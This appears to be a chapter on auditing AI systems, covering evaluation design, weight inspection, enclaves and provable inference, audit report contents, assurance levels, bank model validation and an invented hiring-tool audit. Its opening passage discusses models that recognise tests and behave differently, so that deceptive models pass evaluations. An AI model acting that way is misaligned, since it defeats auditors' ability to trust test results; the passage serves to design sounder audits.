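An organisation can take more care than usual while auditors are present, and a model can respond differently if something about a question suggests a test. The calculation for 3,000 clean answers assumes that the model responds to test questions as it does to real ones. If it doesn't, the 0.1% limit applies only to test questions.

The writer nostalgebraist raised this problem in *nostalgebraist's shortform* after reading a system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks). If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?"

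A pass is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If unsafe models can recognise the test and 90% of them pass, a pass raises it from 50% to only 51%.

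Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks. They can also compare the results with logs of ordinary use and treat a large difference as a warning. Looking for signs in the model's internals is another option, but the lie detectors did poorly on unfamiliar lies, which is a reason not to rely on this alone.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

Auditors can examine a model's weights without taking a copy, which reduces the risk of theft that companies fear from deeper access. The simplest way is to work on the developer's premises, under rules like those of a court-supervised inspection. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. The main costs are travel, secure rooms and staff time. Auditors could still leak what they learn, but so could the company's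 own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. A visit doesn't prove that the model auditors examine is the one customers use.

Auditors can do some of the same work remotely by sending their analysis programs to the developer's servers and getting back only the results. This saves travel, but the developer has to build a flexible and secure connection. Some results could help someone reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to a request. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling these disputes, since otherwise a company could object just to block an awkward test.

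Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access often overlook this. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is an isolated area of a chip that hides data and programs even from the computer's owner. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads its questions, and the chip can issue a signed record of the software that ran.

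According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems not in commercial use. The cost for a leading model is therefore still unclear. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. The signed record covers only what happened in the enclave, not what the company runs for customers on other machines.

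Cryptographic proofs could close that gap. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a free prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The provider publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to one exact set of weights. It can then attach to an answer a proof that those weights produced it, without revealing anything about the weights. An auditor could include the fingerprint in its report, and customers could check that their answers came from the audited weights.

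Such proofs were very slow until recently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's publicly released model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles a request of about that length in roughly a minute on one H100 chip, and about 110 tokens a second when it processes 24 requests together, according to Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to make and covers some 16 million requests.

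These requirements are manageable for an audit. Generating proofs for 3,000 answers at FlashProve's maximum length of 1,024 tokens would take one chip about eight hours, and the proofs would fill 56 gigabytes. Checking them at 17 seconds each would take another 14 hours on an ordinary processor. But many agent tasks are far longer than 1,024 tokens, so the prototype can't yet cover them.

Proving every answer would be far too expensive, because each proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as the answer itself. A provider could instead prove a random sample. Proving 1% of answers would add about 72% to 94% to its chip time, and proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9%. If a service gives a million answers a day and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of them, a random 0.1% sample, or 1,000 answers, would almost certainly include at least one from the cheaper model. Someone other than the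 provider would have to choose the sample, and only after customers had received their answers.

A valid proof shows which weights produced an answer, but not that the weights are safe, that the company trained them as it said, or that the filters and other software around them work. The FlashProve prototype may also contain errors. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it exists as a paper, a formally verified protocol and working code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match.

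Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems have proposed a cheaper method, CommitLLM, in which the provider keeps using its normal chips and commits to records that a customer can later check. They designed it for models with public weights, so it would suit a city that rents Llama from a hosting company better than one that buys access to Claude.

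## What a useful audit report contains

Most people will see only the audit report, however deep the auditor's access. They need to be able to tell from it what the auditor examined and concluded, and how far to rely on those conclusions. Two useful outlines are the template in the European Commission's delegated regulation, which auditors of large platforms must follow, and a shorter list of contents that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of leading AI developers.

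### The system, its purpose and the client

A report should first give the system's name, version and settings, and the dates of the audit. Otherwise a buyer can't tell whether the findings apply to the product on sale. The report should also explain what the system is for, because a chatbot that drafts letters well may be dangerous when a clinic uses it to decide which patients to see first. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list whatever they left out and say why, for example because they ran out of time or were refused access.

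An audit's conclusion can mislead readers when it is quoted without the audit's scope. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The auditor was ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Engler (2021), in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, objected that the audit concerned one use, the hiring of early-career candidates. It did not examine HireVue's facial analysis or its predictions of employees' performance, which had attracted much of the criticism. ORCAA's narrow scope was legitimate, but HireVue's description made the result sound much broader. ORCAA could have required HireVue to state the audit's scope in one sentence whenever it quoted the conclusion.

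Readers also need to know who commissioned the audit, who paid and on what terms to judge the auditor's conflicts of interest. The Commission's template calls for each team member's name, a description of their work and a declaration of interests. The auditor must attach its contract with the platform and disclose any changes to the contract during the audit. A firm that also carried out the previous audit has to explain how it stayed objective.

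Researchers at Northeastern University were similarly open about their audit of pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) states that pymetrics funded the work and that the researchers kept the right to publish their findings. They examined the source code to check whether pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before using them, and looked for ways that staff could bypass the test. They found, with minor reservations, that the company did what it claimed.

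Several of the paper's authors worked for pymetrics, so the audit was not fully independent. The researchers also did not establish whether people who did well in the games later did well in their jobs. But a reader can learn both facts from the paper and discount the result accordingly, which was much harder for someone who had seen only HireVue's announcement.

### Criteria and access

A reader can't tell what "compliant" means unless the report states the criteria. The Commission's regulation requires the auditor to set out, before starting work, the criteria for each obligation and the size of error the auditor will tolerate. The report must describe any later changes of method. These rules make it harder for the auditor to change the pass mark after seeing the results.

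The report should also identify who chose the criteria. Under the regulation, auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Suppose a platform considers a reply to a complaint "timely" if it arrives within 21 days. An auditor who thinks that is too slow can still find the platform compliant and add a remark about the benchmark, which makes the conclusion "positive with comments". A reader who doesn't know that the platform chose the 21-day limit will think better of the result than the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and pass marks.

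A list of the access the auditor requested but did not get is just as important. If an auditor asked for a year of user complaints and received three months, a report that mentions only "a review of complaints" leaves readers unaware that nine months are missing. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, counting the refusal against the company. They cite financial auditing standards for this, but under the Irish version of one of those standards, described earlier, the auditor is to qualify the opinion, disclaim it or withdraw. That rule is safer for AI audits too, because a refusal doesn't show what the missing evidence contains.

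### Methods, results and uncertainty

A useful audit report states how many cases the auditor checked and how the auditor picked them. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether "found no errors" refers to 20 cases or 2,000, or whether those cases were typical. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to justify both choices and bars the platform from interfering in them.

Where the tests took place also matters, because a platform may provide a test environment that differs from the live service. The regulation treats an error in that environment as a misstatement, like a false figure in a document. The auditor must attach its test results. The report should contain enough detail, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, for another auditor with the same access and the unredacted report to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions. They make an exception for techniques unique to the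 auditor.

### From findings to deadlines

An audit report needs to rank its findings and explain the ranking in terms of how serious the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose a report on a hospital's chatbot contains 39 findings about out-of-date documents and one about a prompt that reveals other patients' records. If the auditor lists them in the order of discovery, a busy manager may fix the documents first. The Commission's three labels don't provide a ranking, because they show whether a platform complied with an obligation, not how much harm a breach could cause. The regulation does require auditors to point out when a platform broke a rule for only part of the year.

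The opinion is the auditor's overall judgement, and without one, readers have to form their own from evidence they mostly can't see. It should state a level of assurance, which for platform audits is reasonable assurance. It also needs careful wording, since BDO, for example, gave X a "'Negative' (Qualified)" opinion even though it had found no breaches.

The auditor should mark each redaction in the report, describe the kind of material removed and say whether a conclusion depends on it, as METR did with its table at Anthropic. Otherwise, readers may assume they are seeing all the evidence. The report should also include management's response, so readers know whether the company accepts a finding, disputes it or has already fixed the problem. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, and would record the companies' objections and how the auditor dealt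 with them.

Recommendations need deadlines, because otherwise nobody can show later that the company ignored them. Platform auditors who recommend specific measures must give a timeframe and explain how the measures would change their assessment. "Strengthen age checks" does neither. An adequate recommendation would be "By March 31, reduce the share of test accounts for 12-year-olds that get past the age checks from 30% to below 5%. Our conclusion would then change to positive."

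Finally, a useful report lists the conditions that end its validity, such as a new model or a fixed date. Without this list, a company can keep advertising an audit of software it no longer runs.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can distinguish a few weeks of testing from years of oversight. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

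| Level | Typical work | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | "We found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
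| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and interviews across departments | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure" | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff, and constant monitoring | "The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware; collusion |
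| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by separate teams, including surprise inspections and tests of the chips themselves | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents as a guide but rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can examine any part of the company. At AAL-4, they assume that a well-resourced company is actively trying to deceive them, and their methods include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and paying rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

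Auditors must also be more independent at higher levels. At AAL-1, they need only disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, staff who move between auditors and AI companies must observe a cooling-off period, and at AAL-3, someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit. Accenture could not reach AAL-3 at Anthropic under its current arrangement, because Anthropic pays it.

Only AAL-1 was clearly achievable when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, its interviews and its use of internal data, but it addressed a single question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. A full AAL-2 audit therefore looks feasible but demanding. The proposal's dates for AAL-3 (early 2027) and AAL-4 (late 2027)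 were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

People may mistake the scale for a safety grade. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's precautions are terrible, and the company could still advertise that it had "achieved AAL-3". The conclusion should always appear next to the level.

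A second objection is that AAL-1 is too weak to count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify under some standards in other fields, but include it because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. It does, but "independent test" would be a more accurate name, because a company that bought three weeks of testing could otherwise call itself "audited" in the same way as one that had opened its records for months.

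A single level for the whole audit can also hide uneven work. An auditor might study a model's weights in depth but never see an email about its release. Deeper access doesn't always produce better evidence either, as the experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed. Auditors could avoid both problems by assigning a level to each conclusion.

Finally, AAL-3 requires a lead auditor to stay for years, and long relationships can make auditors lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose separate teams and an oversight body that inspects the audits, both of which would reduce this risk. They describe the levels as preliminary sketches, and buyers and regulators should treat them as such for now.

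### Reports that stay inside the company

The best-known method for internal audits of AI comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Suppose an insurer is building a chatbot to advise customers on claims. The audit would have five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the chatbot is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
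2. Mapping. They find out who builds and approves each part, interview those people and start a list of ways the chatbot could fail.
3. Collecting documents. They gather records such as the source of the training data and the results of earlier tests. A missing record is itself a finding.
4. Testing. They try to make the chatbot fail, for instance by asking about an excluded illness in several different ways, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
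5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, and the company decides whether to launch the chatbot, repair it or abandon it. The auditors write a summary report and agree on a plan for repairs.

The method leaves a record of who knew what before the launch, which an outside auditor could use later. Its main weakness, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge, is that internal auditors share their employer's interests. These auditors can recommend abandoning the chatbot, but the method can't give them the power to stop its launch.

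American banks have dealt with the same problem for longer. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective people who understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. The staff who validated a model should generally not have built it, should not use it and should have no stake in the verdict. They were supposed to examine the design and the evidence behind it, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank was supposed to review each model at least once a year, and its internal auditors were supposed to check separately whether this whole system worked.

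The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the old letter in April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of check but lets each bank decide how often to validate a model. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model may therefore be less able to persuade the bank by citing the regulator's expectations.

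The new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as chatbots. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains that these models are new and changing rapidly. A commentary in American Banker (2026) complained that the exclusion left bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves.

In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It suggests that they judge a system by the consequences of failure and not by its sophistication, so a simple program that can send payments may need more control than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's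 new term for AI in general.)

### Validating a model that the bank can't open

Banks buy many of their models. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may not share a model's code, data or method, but still considers validation good practice. The bank first asks the vendor for an account of the model's design, the data behind it, its test results and its limits. The consultancy RiskSpan advises banks to negotiate for this evidence, and for the vendor's help with later validation, before they buy.

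The bank can then check the model against its own customers' history, which the vendor doesn't have. Suppose a credit model predicts that 200 of the 5,000 borrowers in one score band (4%) will default, and 310 do. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30, so the model underestimates the risk of default in this group. The bank can adjust the predictions, lend less to these customers or demand a correction without seeing any code.

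The bank can also build a simpler "challenger" model and investigate the cases where it disagrees with the vendor's model. RiskSpan points out that the challenger can serve as a backup if the bank has to stop using the vendor's model. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, since both may have learned from the same flawed data.

This method can't assess the rejection of applicants who would have repaid, because the bank never learns which ones they were. An employer has the same difficulty with applicants it didn't hire. Lending to a few borrowers just below the cutoff, or interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants, would provide some of the missing evidence at a modest cost.

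### Three versions of one report

A report detailed enough for engineers may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while other employees and government bodies get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

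Versions of an audit report can differ in detail without misleading anyone if they agree on every conclusion and serious finding. Suppose an auditor finds that a certain prompt makes a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' balances.

| Reader | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Board and engineers | The exact prompt, the faulty code, the names of the managers responsible and the full test records |
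| Regulator | The prompt and test records, the number of customers affected, and the bank's reasons for each public redaction |
| Public | "In 6 of 50 attempts, the chatbot revealed another customer's balance. The bank changed it on May 4, and the fault did not recur in 500 further attempts. This version omits the prompt." |

A member of the public can decide from the last row whether to trust the chatbot, and an attacker learns very little from it. The sentence "The auditor identified opportunities to strengthen privacy, which the bank has addressed" would also be true but misleading. A good check of a summary is whether someone who relied on it would change their mind after reading the full report. Anthropic's public statement that AI was "not yet" doubling its research speed might have failed that check.

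### A specimen report

Alder Stores, an invented retailer, uses an invented tool called ShiftRank to decide whom to interview. A minimal report might consist of this table:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,000 | 1,000 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Women | 4,000 | 840 (21%) | 0.84 |
| Under 40 | 6,000 | 1,440 (24%) | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 0.83 |

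Every ratio is above 0.8, so Alder's managers would probably do nothing. A rejected applicant would learn nothing about the reason. The table also gives no idea how much the ratios might vary with another group of similar applicants. A standard approximation, in which *e* is about 2.718, gives a 95% range:

range = ratio × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − rate₁) ÷ advanced₁ + (1 − rate₂) ÷ advanced₂))

Women advanced at a rate of 0.21 (840 women) and men at a rate of 0.25 (1,000 men), so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.77 to 0.91. Here is a version of the report that a reader could act on.

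| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| System | ShiftRank 3.2, made by Corvane, as Alder used it from January 1 to June 30, 2026. Alder interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. |
| Purpose | Choosing whom to interview for shop-floor jobs. The audit does not cover management jobs. |
| Client and fee | Alder chose the auditor and paid a fixed $60,000. The auditor does no other work for Alder or Corvane. |
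| Criteria | (A) Alder's choice: no impact ratio below 0.80. (B) The auditor's choice: nothing in the tool may put a group at a disadvantage unless evidence links it to job performance. Both date from before the auditor saw any results. |
| Access | The auditor received all applications and scores and could run the tool. Corvane refused to provide the training data, so the auditor can't explain how the tool learned its scoring. |
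| Methods | The auditor calculated ratios for 8,000 applicants, reran their applications with the career-gap filter off, and submitted 500 pairs of applications that differed only in graduation year (2012 or 1992). |
| Results | Women: 0.84 (95% range 0.77 to 0.91). Applicants aged 40 and over: 0.83 (0.76 to 0.92). Another 1,000 applicants gave neither sex nor age, and 230 of them advanced. In the most extreme case, they would lower the women's ratio to 0.61. |
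| Finding 1: serious | The tool rejects anyone with a career gap of more than a year, which excluded 600 women and 150 men. With this filter off, 144 of those women and 36 of those men would have advanced, and the women's ratio would have been 0.95. Alder has no evidence that a gap predicts poor work. |
| Finding 2: serious | An earlier graduation year lowers the score. In 22 pairs only the 2012 graduate advanced, and in 2 pairs only the 1992 graduate did. |
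| Finding 3: moderate | Rejected applicants can't ask for a person to review their application. |
| Opinion | With reasonable assurance: ShiftRank met criterion A for sex and age in this period and failed criterion B for both. No opinion on race, which Alder does not record, or on whether high scorers do the job well. |
| Redactions | Corvane removed one paragraph on how the filter reads dates. No finding depends on it. |
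| Response | Alder accepts all three findings. Corvane disputes finding 2 and argues that recent education matters in shop work, but it supplied no evidence. |
| Deadlines | By September 30, Alder will switch off the filter and offer interviews to the 180 people it would have advanced. By October 31, it will hide graduation years from the tool and introduce human review on request. The auditor will retest by November 30 and publish the result. |
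| Valid until | August 31, 2027, or earlier if Alder changes the version, the cutoff score, the filters or the kind of job. |
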